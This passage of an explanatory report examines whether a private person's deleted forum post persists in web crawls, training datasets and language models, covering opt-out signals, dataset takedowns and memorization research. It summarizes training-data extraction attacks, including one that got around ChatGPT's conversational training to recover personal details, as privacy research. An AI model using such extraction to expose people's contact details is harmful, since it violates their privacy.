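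The researchers traced this to two causes. Newer Common Crawl releases contained a good deal of old text, and deduplication missed copies that differed slightly. A crawl's date is when the crawler visited, and a page can be far older. If the site that mirrors Joan's forum stays online, a crawl from 2027 can capture words that she wrote in 2016 and the forum deleted in 2026.

Developers also reuse old crawls. The FineWeb-2 dataset draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots from summer 2013 to April 2024, and EngGPT2, a model released in 2026, was trained on it. A page deleted in 2014 could therefore reach a model twelve years later without anyone crawling it again.

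Withdrawing a whole dataset does not necessarily end its use either. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of images of people. Microsoft had taken down one of them, MS-Celeb-1M, which contained photographs of about 100,000 people, and Duke University had taken down another, DukeMTMC, which contained surveillance footage from its campus. Researchers kept using both because other people still hosted copies and had built new datasets from the same images. Someone who downloaded a derived dataset under a new name might not know that the original had been withdrawn.

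### What an audit found behind the links

Image datasets often consist of links, so deleting an image from its original website can keep it out of later downloads. CommonPool, which covers 12.8 billion captioned images, is distributed as a table of web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants the images runs a script that downloads them from the original websites.

Hong and colleagues ran this script in April 2025 on a random 0.1% of the entries. They used software to read text in the images and flag anything that looked like a name, an address or an identity number. Then they checked the flagged items by hand, because the software often mistook random digits for account numbers.

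The researchers counted CVs cautiously. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing fake and illegible documents left 805. The researchers then kept only the 168 whose owners they could confirm online, for example through a LinkedIn profile that shared at least three details with the CV. Scaled up to the full dataset, this gives between 136,000 and 200,000 images, and the published estimate of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range. The true number is probably higher, because the method leaves out real people whom the researchers could not confirm online.

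CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by blurring faces during the download, but users can turn the blurring off. Hong and colleagues estimate that it also misses at least 100 million faces.

The failed downloads are the most informative result for someone who wants to delete a picture. Every image was available when the makers assembled CommonPool in March 2023. Two years later, the script could no longer download images from 21.4% of the links in the sample. About a third of these failures were dead links, and in another 19% the website refused access. Some of the rest may have been temporary connection problems, but many images were missing from new downloads without anyone having contacted the dataset's makers.

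Deleting a picture at its source can therefore keep it from people who download CommonPool later. It doesn't remove copies that were already downloaded, and the caption stays in the table. If Joan had posted a photograph captioned "Joan Pell after her Crohn's operation", the caption would still reveal her illness.

Deleting a web page also doesn't remove copies on other sites. Hong and colleagues traced one document with a US social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. The image in CommonPool came from a different hosting site, so deleting the social media post would not have affected it. Twenty of the 168 confirmed CVs also appeared on more than one image host.

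Text datasets usually contain the text itself, so nobody has to return to the original page. Dataset makers could get the benefit of CommonPool's design by rechecking every address before a training run and dropping pages that no longer exist. This would remove Joan's original post even if she never sent a request. But it would require contacting billions of pages, and it would also remove a great deal of harmless text from sites that had merely moved or closed. Dataset makers could reduce the work by checking only the kinds of page that often contain personal details, such as forums.

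### Opt-out signals belong to websites

Developers who want to respect people's wishes usually check robots.txt rather than whether a page still exists. A site's operator can block Common Crawl with two lines in this file, one naming its crawler, CCBot, and the other disallowing the whole site. CCBot then stops collecting new pages there, but the archive keeps the ones it already has.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites earlier work in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file, but Hong and colleagues mention accusations that AI crawlers had ignored it. In the 2025 study's sample, 64.1% of robots.txt files contained only rules that applied to every crawler, with none specific to AI crawlers.

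Website operators began to restrict AI crawlers in large numbers during 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) documented the early part of this change by using the Wayback Machine to reconstruct past robots.txt files and terms of service for about 14,000 web domains. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training set, and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. These restrictions did not remove any text from C4, which was built from an April 2019 crawl.

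More recent figures suggest that blocking has become normal for news publishers. Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* cites a sample of 100 news sites, 79 of which block at least one crawler that collects training data. News sites have a commercial reason to block these crawlers, but a patients' forum run by volunteers may never have edited its robots.txt file to do so.

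An opt-out may not reflect a decision by the site's owner. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) compares robots.txt files with the templates that web hosts and shop platforms supply. Shoptet, IdoSell and the German host PixelX include an AI opt-out in their customers' files by default, while Cloudflare and Squarespace let owners switch one on. Joan's post could therefore be protected only because of the company that hosts the forum, and could lose that protection if the forum moves to another host.

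The same study distinguishes machine-readable signals from statements in ordinary language, such as a comment in robots.txt with no machine-readable equivalent. A line in Joan's post asking people not to copy it would be an even weaker signal, since a crawler would save it with the rest of the page.

Common Crawl is taking part in AIPREF, an effort within the internet standards body IETF to let websites express preferences about how others use their content, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) notes that robots.txt offers only a yes or no and cannot, for instance, permit use only in non-commercial models. AIPREF could fix this weakness, but the website's operator would still set the preferences, so Joan would not get a choice of her own.

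Spawning, a company that builds opt-out systems, has a tool that lets individuals search for their material and ask for its removal, and Hugging Face has connected the tool to CommonPool. Hong and colleagues doubt that this amounts to meaningful consent, because people first have to know that the dataset exists and suspect they are in it.

### Datasets whose makers did remove data

LAION-5B is a set of five billion captioned images in which somebody found their own medical records. Its makers withdrew it in December 2023, after the researcher David Thiel found child sexual abuse material among the linked images. In August 2024 they released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 links that they had matched against lists from child-protection organisations and other partners. They designed the release so that people with the old version could compare the two and delete the same entries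 from their own copies.

LAION's clean-up was easier than rewriting Common Crawl's files, because LAION only had to delete rows from a table. Possessing the material was also a crime, and specialist organisations had already catalogued much of it. Neither was true for the person with the medical records. The clean-up shows that dataset makers can remove entries from a huge collection, but Joan could not count on them to do the same for her.

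The closest thing to a working erasure procedure is the one for The Stack, a dataset of public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The dataset was built by BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. Programmers can enter their username in a search tool called "Am I in The Stack?", see which of their projects the dataset includes, and ask BigCode to exclude them. BigCode leaves the material out of the next version, and the terms of use require everyone who has downloaded The Stack to switch to the newest usable version.

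For people who follow the terms, that last condition deals with the old downloads that kept MS-Celeb-1M in use. The procedure also works because code on GitHub belongs to a named account, so BigCode can find a person's files and check that the right person is asking. In a web crawl, Joan's post is stored under a forum's address, and the mirrored copy is under the address of a site she has no connection with. A comparable tool for web text would have to search for names or exact sentences, and unless it checked who was searching, it would help snoopers as much as Joan. LAION's makers offered an open search tool so people could find their own pictures, but Hong and colleagues point out that others could use it to gather information about someone else.

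### Applying today's opt-outs to yesterday's crawls

Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss universities, was trained on web crawls filtered according to later opt-outs. *Apertus* (2025) describes this method as "robots.txt with hindsight". The developers collected the crawling permissions that websites had set by January 2025 and removed all data from sites that had opted out of popular AI crawlers, including pages captured years before the opt-out. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) continues the practice, so when a page's owner opts out, the developers also exclude earlier captures of the same address.

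If Joan's forum blocked AI crawlers today, this rule would keep her 2016 post out of the next Apertus training set, even though Common Crawl's files still contain it. But the rule depends on the site's robots.txt file, which doesn't change when a post is deleted. If the forum deleted Joan's post without blocking AI crawlers, the filter would let the old capture through. It would also let through the copy on the advertising site unless that site had opted out.

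The developers also remove personally identifiable information from their text, which might catch Joan's phone number. For requests that arrive later, the terms for downloading Apertus describe an output filter. The developers promise to publish a file of hashes, which are codes computed from the data in question, and advise users to download it every six months and apply it to the model's answers. According to the download page, no filter was available yet when Apertus launched in September 2025. Anyone can run Apertus, so the protection also depends on users applying the filter.

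Images are harder to filter because developers often do not know whether the source website has opted out. *Apertus 1.5* compares two rules for MINT-1T, a large collection of documents with text and images. Excluding only sites known to have opted out would remove about 2% of the collection. Keeping only images from sites in the developers' database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%. Almost all the difference consists of images from sites with no recorded preference, so the result depends mainly on whether developers treat a missing record as permission. Some datasets give only the address of an image host or the name of another dataset, and the developers report that filtering these by website is not technically possible.

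### What compliance costs

Developers might resist such filters if they made models much worse. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measured the effect on performance using FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb limited to educational pages. The researchers removed every document from sites that blocked any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the filtered and unfiltered text. The filter made almost no difference to scores on general knowledge, but models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the training data excluded major publishers.

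These were small models, and operators have had almost two more years to add restrictions, so the effect could be larger for a leading model today. The experiment also discarded entire websites, which is far more drastic than an erasure request. If a million people each had a 200-token post removed from FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, the dataset would lose about 0.001% of its text. A developer would hardly notice the missing text and would spend most of the money on finding the posts and checking the requests.

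### Whom Joan would have to ask

| Copy of the post | Whom to ask | What changes if they agree |
|---|---|---|
| The live pages | The forum and the operators of the two copying sites | Later crawls find nothing at these addresses |
| Common Crawl's archive | Common Crawl | Later crawls skip the addresses and the index hides them, but the old files keep the text |
| The Wayback Machine | The Internet Archive | The public can no longer open the saved pages |
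| Published training sets | The makers of each dataset | New versions leave the post out, while earlier downloads stay the same |
| Companies' own crawls and training sets | Each AI company | The company can delete the post, but Joan cannot check |
| Copies that other people downloaded | Often nobody she can identify | Nothing, unless the holders update their copies |

Joan should first search for an exact sentence from her post and save the address of every page that contains it. Her next requests should go to the two copying sites and the forum, because a new crawl could capture any page that is still live. The forum may also have to inform other controllers under the GDPR, but it probably doesn't know about the advertising site that took the thread.

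Joan can then write to the archives and to the makers of the datasets she has identified. FineWeb-2, for instance, has a removal form. She needs to send each AI company a separate request, and she should ask it to put her on a suppression list so that it does not collect the post again from an old Common Crawl file.

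## How much do trained models memorize about ordinary people?

If Joan's post entered a training set before the forum deleted it, a model trained on that set might be able to reproduce her phone number, or it might only have become slightly better at predicting how people write about Crohn's disease. Researchers have four main tests for memorization. Their published results range from almost nothing to at least 1% of a training set, largely because the tests measure different things.

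### Four tests and what they prove

In verbatim extraction, the tester prompts a model without supplying the text being tested for and looks for training data in the output. If the model printed Joan's name with her full phone number, the match probably wouldn't be chance. A failed attempt proves much less, because another prompt might have worked. The tester also has to check each result against the training data, because models readily produce fake addresses and numbers in the right format. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes such a check on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. In 5,000 queries that named nobody, GPT-J produced 374 different email addresses that appear in its training data, which included an archive of emails from the energy company Enron.

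Extraction with a known prefix is easier and finds much more memorized text. The tester gives the model the beginning of a passage from the training set and checks whether it continues with the same words. The best-known early extraction attack found about 600 memorized examples from a 40-gigabyte training set, whereas *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports that GPT-J memorized at least 1% of its training data. But this test shows what a model can complete for someone who already has most of the text, and a stranger who wants Joan's number probably does not have the post that leads up to it.

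Membership inference tests whether a record was in the training set. Training makes the training text more probable to the model, so the tester checks whether the model gives Joan's post a higher probability than similar posts it was not trained on. A reliable positive result would help Joan show that a developer had used her post, but not that anyone could get her number out of the model.

The fourth test measures how strongly a model associates a name with a fact. The tester might compare the probability of "Joan Pell is a nurse" with the probabilities of the same sentence with other occupations. This can detect information that a model expresses in new words, which the first two tests miss, but it cannot establish where the information came from. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) explains that the output alone does not show whether a correct answer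 came from a memorized record, clues in the prompt, several indirect details in the training data or a guess based on what is common.

### The early extraction attacks

The early attack, described in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), was on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Researchers generated 600,000 samples of text and picked out 1,800 that looked memorized. By searching online and, with OpenAI's help, in the original training data, they confirmed that 604 were memorized. Of these, 46 contained the names of individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details for people or companies. AIhub's *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?* (2021) describes one man whose details GPT-2 had memorized even though a web search found them on only six pages. Joan's post was on three pages, and crawlers may have captured each page many times.

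Developers later trained chatbots to hold conversations and decline some requests, which made memorized text less visible. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports an attack that got around this training in ChatGPT. The researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training data. They found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the 15,000 outputs they checked for it.

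That percentage describes outputs produced under attack, and it counts web addresses and social media handles as well as phone numbers. The researchers say they recovered information about "dozens of individuals". When they tried a simpler method that left ChatGPT's conversational behaviour intact, only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to copied passages. However, they could check the outputs only against public web text, because OpenAI had not released the training set. When they searched for 494 outputs by hand, they found 150 online, but their own collection contained only 70 of these.

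### Why most of the text cannot fit

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model can memorize. It counts a text as memorized only to the extent that the model predicts the text better than it could from general knowledge alone, because a model may correctly complete a sum it has never seen.

To separate the two, they compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge. If the reference model gives a text probability *q* and the trained model gives it probability *p*, the memorized information is log₂(max(*p*, *q*)/*q*) bits. For example, general knowledge doesn't help predict a random ten-digit phone number, so *q* is 1 in 10 billion. If training raises the probability to 1 in 8, the model has memorized about 30 of the number's 33 bits.

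To find the limit, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. They enlarged the training set until the total memorized information stopped growing. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, another word for a weight. For a model with 8 billion weights and a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, this gives:

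- 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes
- 28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

If training divided this capacity evenly, a 200-token post like Joan's would get about 0.4 bits. Her phone number alone needs 33 bits, as much as roughly 17,000 tokens would get. The model also needs capacity for grammar and general facts, so it cannot store most of its training text word for word.

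The estimate of 3.6 bits per weight comes from models with at most 20 million weights, so applying it to a model 400 times larger is an extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a different set-up. For the 8-billion-weight model, these values give a total of 0.8 to 4 gigabytes, which is still far too little.

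The calculation is less reassuring for bigger models. A model with a trillion weights, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, would have about a quarter of a bit of capacity per token. Split evenly, that would give Joan's post 48 bits, more than enough to store her number if the model needed no capacity for anything else.

But training divides capacity unevenly. Ordinary sentences take up little because the model can mostly predict them from general patterns. A phone number has no such pattern, so the model has to store it digit by digit or fail to predict it. When text is repeated in the training set, training has more chances to reduce that failure. Even the 8-billion-weight model has room for about 870 million random phone numbers if it stores nothing else. A model without the capacity to store everything could therefore still store Joan's number.

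Morris and colleagues also trained models on passages from FineWeb. With enough training text, the models completed training passages no more often than passages outside the training set, so their remaining correct completions reflected predictable wording. But the researchers had first removed all duplicate passages, including some that FineWeb's own filters had missed, so the result is good evidence about text that occurs once but weaker evidence about a post that other sites copied and crawlers captured repeatedly.

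Their experiments also suggest that Joan could not prove that a developer trained on her post. The researchers predict that common membership tests do no better than chance on average text once a model has been trained on 100 or more tokens per weight. The 8-billion-weight model in the example was trained on 1,875 tokens per weight. The tests might still work on unusual text, since the prediction is only about averages.

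### How uneven memorization can be

Research on books shows that a model can memorize one text far more thoroughly than most others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the researchers could extract nearly the whole book from its first few words. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that extraction from four commercial models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, worked in some cases and failed in others.

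Someone who tested Llama on a few obscure novels might have wrongly concluded that it does not memorize books. Testing a model on a few people could lead to the same mistake about personal information. But a famous novel is a poor guide to how likely a model is to memorize Joan's post, because the web contains far more copies and quotations of the novel.

### When the prompt gives the answer away

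Memorization is harder to test for personal details than for books because many personal details follow patterns. A model given the name Joan Pell could produce a Gmail address of the form firstname.lastname without having memorized anything about her. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated how much apparent leakage is explained by clues like her name. They tested email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages on three models with 560 million to 13 billion weights. The training data was public, so they could check what it contained.

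The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers when given the 100 tokens that preceded each one in the training set. The researchers then calculated how much of each answer the prompt already contained, using the longest run of characters the two shared. The overlap averaged 85% for the phone numbers the model got right and 18% for those it got wrong. In many of the successful cases, the prompt included a fax number that differed from the answer by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues excluded prompts that contained half the answer or more, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

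Prompts built around a person's name did even worse, recovering about 0.06% of email addresses and almost no phone numbers. Most of the recovered email addresses were Gmail addresses that closely resembled the name. The few correct phone numbers were all Russian, and each person's email address contained the digits of their phone number. Eight kinds of membership test scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing.

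Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the risk. That seems right for the models they tested, but these are small by current standards, and the study does not cover information that developers add after the first stage of training. Excluding prompts with clues also excludes addresses that the model had memorized but could also have guessed. A person can receive unwanted email whether a model memorized their address or guessed it.

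Some contact details also leaked when the prompts contained no clues. When prompted for lists of contact details, the largest model produced 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers that the researchers counted as real. These made up less than 1% of what it generated, and some of the phone numbers may have matched real ones by chance. GPT-J's 374 Enron addresses also came from prompts without names. Results from one training set may not hold for another, especially one that contains an entire email archive.

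### Which facts models connect with a name

A model could state Joan's diagnosis without copying anything she wrote, so testing whether it links her to the diagnosis matters more than testing for exact copies. An early study, *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), found that models rarely matched a name to the right email address if the two seldom appeared together in the training data, but did much better when they appeared together often.

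*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) extended this kind of test to people's occupation, languages, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. The study covered 200 people listed in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 15 models with 410 million to 70 billion weights. Half the people had a high web presence, judged by the length, page views and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles, and half had a low one.

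The models had to rank the true value above 100 alternatives. To reduce credit for good guesses, the score subtracts the probability the model assigns to the same answer for an unnamed person and for people with similar-looking names. A fact counted as memorized only if the true value ranked first in all 11 phrasings of the statement. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B had memorized 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. Mistral 7B had memorized 29.0% and 13.5%, respectively.

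Larger models did not always memorize more. In Pythia, a family of models built for research, the memorization rate for lesser-known people rose from 4.4% at 410 million weights to 11.7% at 6.9 billion, then dropped to 9.5% at 12 billion. Llama's 70-billion-weight model scored lower than its 8-billion-weight model on the same group. A Mistral model with 24 billion weights memorized none of the five facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, perhaps because its developers filtered or deduplicated the training data more heavily. Size has had a clearer effect on exact copying. In the 2023 extraction study, copied passages made up 0.29% of the output of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model and 0.79% of the output of a 65-billion-weight one.

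If Staufer's threshold is lowered to one successful phrasing, Llama 3.1 8B's rate for well-known people rises above 80%. The stricter threshold measures how consistently a model produces a fact, but the lower one is closer to what matters for privacy, because a stranger needs only one prompt that works.

Accuracy also varies widely with the kind of fact. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested eight models on 50 kinds of fact about 100 famous people. More than 80% of the birth dates that GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave were right, while a random guess would be right less than once in 35,000 attempts. The commercial models were often just as accurate about religion, party membership and sexual orientation. Most answers about medical conditions, net worth and step-parents were wrong, although the models often gave them with moderate confidence. A false diagnosis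 attached to a real name can also do harm, even if no record in the training set matches it.

Whether the newest models can identify a person still depends on how well known that person is. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could identify the writers of anonymous texts, and had them rate how familiar they were with each writer's name or username. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, named about 90% of the accounts it rated as very familiar. It named none of the unfamiliar ones except at its maximum reasoning effort, when it named 8%. A model's own rating is an indirect measure of what was in its training data. In a test on reviewers of machine learning papers, the best available proxy for a reviewer's presence in that data correlated only modestly (0.31) with the model's success.

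### What tests on private people have found

Unlike even the lesser-known people in Staufer's sample, Joan has no entry in a public database. The most direct evidence about people like her comes from Staufer and Morehouse's second experiment, in which 303 adults in 19 EU countries tested GPT-4o on their own names. Each participant chose three facts, supplied the true answers, and judged whether the model's top answer was correct. The table shows some of the results.

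| Fact | People who chose it | Top answers that were correct | People who said the fact was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 51 | 27 |
| Native language | 56 | 43 | 37 |
| Eye colour | 54 | 39 | 18 |
| Residence | 24 | 7 | 14 |
| Date of birth | 44 | 2 | 22 |
| Occupation | 30 | 2 | 25 |
| Employer | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Phone number | 4 | 0 | 2 |

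The model did well on traits with few possible values. It was right about sex or gender 94% of the time. It was also right about the number of people a participant had killed in seven cases out of eight, but it could guess zero without training data about the participant. People who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50% accuracy, compared with 28% for the others.

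The high scores that Staufer and Morehouse report are weak evidence of memorization, because their prompts included the first two letters of the true answer, mixed in with 20 random pairs of letters. They argue that guessing the most common answer cannot explain all the scores, since the model often identified less common traits such as blue eyes. But the letters "bl" after the words "eye colour" make "blue" easy to guess. Luo and colleagues found the same problem with phone numbers.

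Even with the same hints, GPT-4o got only two of 30 occupations right, although most of the participants who tested their occupation said it was online. The method tends to cut long answers short, so it may have missed some correct dates of birth, but it worked well for the birth dates of famous people. GPT-4o apparently had not stored most of these private facts in a form that the test could recover, even when they were on the web.

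This is still thin evidence for someone in Joan's position. Only four people tested a phone number and nine a medical condition, although in an earlier survey these were among the details people most feared a model might reveal. All the answers came from one model, released in 2024. The model's confidence about participants fell between its confidence about celebrities and about invented names, and the values for participants formed two clusters, one high and one low. Training may have left a recognisable trace of some participants in the weights, or the model may have been more confident about some kinds of fact than others.

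A model's answer may also describe the wrong person if several people are named Joan Pell. Adding Joan's town to the prompt would help specify which one is meant, but Staufer and colleagues warn that extra context can steer a model towards stereotypes.

### Rare on average, but not for everyone

One reading of this evidence is that memorization poses little risk to ordinary people. A model has too little capacity to store most posts, Luo and colleagues recovered hardly any contact details without strong clues, and GPT-4o failed on most of the individual facts that private people tested. A stranger who wants Joan's phone number would be more likely to find it by searching the web. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* adds that details that occur often enough for a model to learn, such as a celebrity's birthday, may no longer be private.

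The other reading focuses on the people whose data a model does reproduce. Even a low rate can affect many people in a large population. If a model had memorized the phone numbers of one in 10,000 of the 478,000 users in the *De-Health* collection of medical forum posts, that would be about 48 people. Disclosing information can also do harm when it has already been published elsewhere. The researchers who attacked GPT-2 recovered the contact details of someone who had published them for a software project. They argued that a model which repeats such details in another setting violates the person's privacy, even though the details were never secret. That argument would also apply to Joan, who gave her phone number to other patients so that they could recommend a doctor.

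The two readings are compatible. The average matters for judging whether AI models are a major new source of exposed phone numbers, and so far it suggests that they are not. It has little bearing on Joan's own request, because her post might be one of the exceptions. That is more plausible than the capacity calculation suggests, because the post has three copies online and her combination of name and number is unusual, but there is not enough evidence to estimate the probability.

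Joan can't easily tell whether a model has memorized her number. If she asks a chatbot for it and gets a wrong answer, another prompt might still work, and even a right answer may have come from a copy the chatbot found through web search. The developer has both the training set and the weights, so it can look for her post in the training set and test whether the model completes it with web search switched off. It can then repeat the test with invented numbers to see whether the model is more likely to produce the real one.

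## If a record is removed before training, does the next model know less?

Suppose a developer finds Joan's post in its training set and deletes it before training the next model. Researchers can test the effect of such a deletion by training two models that differ only in whether the record was included. These experiments show that removal works, but that one record usually has little effect on what a model learns. How much the next model knows depends mainly on how many other copies remain.

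### Two training runs that differ only in chosen records

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the order in which the model processed it. The researchers sorted documents of their own into 7,814 pairs of similar length, source and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to include. They then reran the 50-billion-token stage that follows the main training, with the same text in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of the chunks with the chosen documents. They used the institute's released model as the version trained without these documents.

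Removing a single record before training does change the next model. Training once on a previously unseen document made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average, after subtracting the change in a paired document that was held out. The included document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the change varied so much between documents that the researchers could rarely use it to tell whether a particular one had been included. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out documents, they caught only 3.8% of the included ones, even though they could compare the model with a nearly identical one that no outsider would normally have.

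Groups of documents were much easier to detect. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. Joan's forum would therefore have a better chance than Joan of proving that a developer used its posts, if it had similar posts that the developer had not used and a closely matched model for comparison.

The rerun also made the model better at predicting documents it wasn't trained on. For research papers, this improvement was larger than the extra effect of including a particular paper (0.042 against 0.023 in log-probability per token), because the researchers had added many other papers. If a developer removes only Joan's post, the next model will still learn how patients write about Crohn's disease from other posts on the same forum, but it won't learn her phone number from those posts.

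After Banaei and colleagues applied the institute's full procedure for turning a raw model into a chatbot to both versions, 89% of the average effect remained.

### Why the number of copies matters

Repeated copies of a passage make a model more likely to reproduce it, because each copy moves the weights further in the same direction. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training set about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Models trained on deduplicated text were much less vulnerable to attacks that extract training text.

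Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, popularised removing any passage of at least 50 tokens that appears elsewhere word for word. They warned that this was not enough to protect medical records or bank passwords, which developers should never use for training. Deduplication normally leaves one copy of a passage, so it does not give a person who asks for erasure what they want.

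Banaei and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by inserting some research papers several times:

| Copies in training | Average rise in the probability of each token | Papers detected, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% |
| 4 | 8% | 41% |
| 8 | 17% | 79% |

The detection rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. Log-probability rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32.

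A proportional rise per token can still produce the steep increase that Kandpal and colleagues found, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the OLMo experiment, going from one copy to ten would add about 0.18 to the log-probability of each token. Over a 40-token passage, that adds up to about 7, which makes the passage roughly 1,100 times (*e*⁷) more likely. The close agreement between the two studies is partly luck, since they used different models. But the calculation shows how a few extra copies can make a model far more likely to reproduce a whole passage.

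### What models learned about invented people

Probability is an indirect measure of what a model knows about a person. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested recall more directly by inventing people and inserting their biographies into training data. Each biography included details such as a birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and identity number. They also inserted court cases, chat logs and book passages. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, then trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained otherwise identical models without any of these texts.

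The 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller dataset could pick out a missing detail from a biography nearly every time if the training data contained 16 copies of the biography and the prompt included the rest of it. It did much worse when given only the person's name. A model sometimes memorized one detail about a person but not another from the same text.

The researchers could detect little from a single copy. For the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best test of whether a biography was in the training data scored 0.57 for one copy, where 0.5 means guessing. The score rose to 0.69 for four copies, 0.90 for 16 and 1.0 for 64.

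The models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less from the same number of copies, so a larger training set dilutes sensitive text. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is the same proportion as 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, the size of FineWeb. But Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorize text from fewer copies. Leading models have more weights and more training data than the Hubble models, so Joan cannot tell from the experiment how many copies of her post would be too many.

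In the chat-log tests, models given a username did little better than chance at choosing that user's description from ten candidates. When they were given the description and asked for the username, their best accuracy was 34%, for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing. A developer that asked only the first kind of question might wrongly conclude that its model had learned nothing about these users.

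### When the copies are not identical

Websites often change a text when they copy it, by cutting a sentence or correcting the spelling. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), a study from Imperial College London, measured how much such altered copies contribute to memorization. A membership test, which tries to tell whether a passage was in the training data, scored 0.59 when the data contained a 100-token passage once and 0.90 when it contained ten exact copies. It still scored 0.87 when nine of the ten copies each had four tokens changed.

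Their later paper, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), tested four models with roughly 1 billion to 3 billion weights. A copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and a copy with half its tokens replaced contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. The researchers call this "mosaic memory" because models assemble a passage from overlapping fragments.

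Deduplication misses many inexact copies. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a training set whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. Passages with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, more than 20,000 other copies with varying differences. The researchers chose passages that were already very common, so the figure doesn't estimate how many copies a forum post would have. But it shows that a developer can remove every exact match and still leave altered copies that reinforce the model's memory of a passage.

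The Imperial researchers found that a paraphrase added only 0.13 to 0.34 as much to a model's memory of the original wording as an exact copy did, and that this effect seemed to come mostly from words the two shared. Joan, though, cares more about whether a model learns her number and diagnosis than whether it remembers the wording. When Wei and colleagues trained models on several paraphrases of each biography, the models could still supply the personal details. At high repetition, the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases did better when given only a name than the one trained on identical copies. Varied wording apparently helped it learn the facts separately from any one sentence.

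Removing a fact is therefore harder than removing a text. *Rewriting History* (2025) added and removed documents about particular facts, then trained models on the altered data. Removing documents consistently made the models less likely to learn a fact, but it "does not always prevent learning". A search for the fact may miss documents that express it indirectly. To remove facts from Persian training text, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed the subject's Persian name completely, because a model may link a name to a fact several sentences away. The equivalent for Joan would be to remove every text that names her, which goes well beyond most erasure requests and would also affect other people called Joan Pell.

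### Old data can fade, but reuse renews it

A model partly overwrites what it learned earlier as training continues. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion weights each, inserting certain texts during only one part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. The researchers recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

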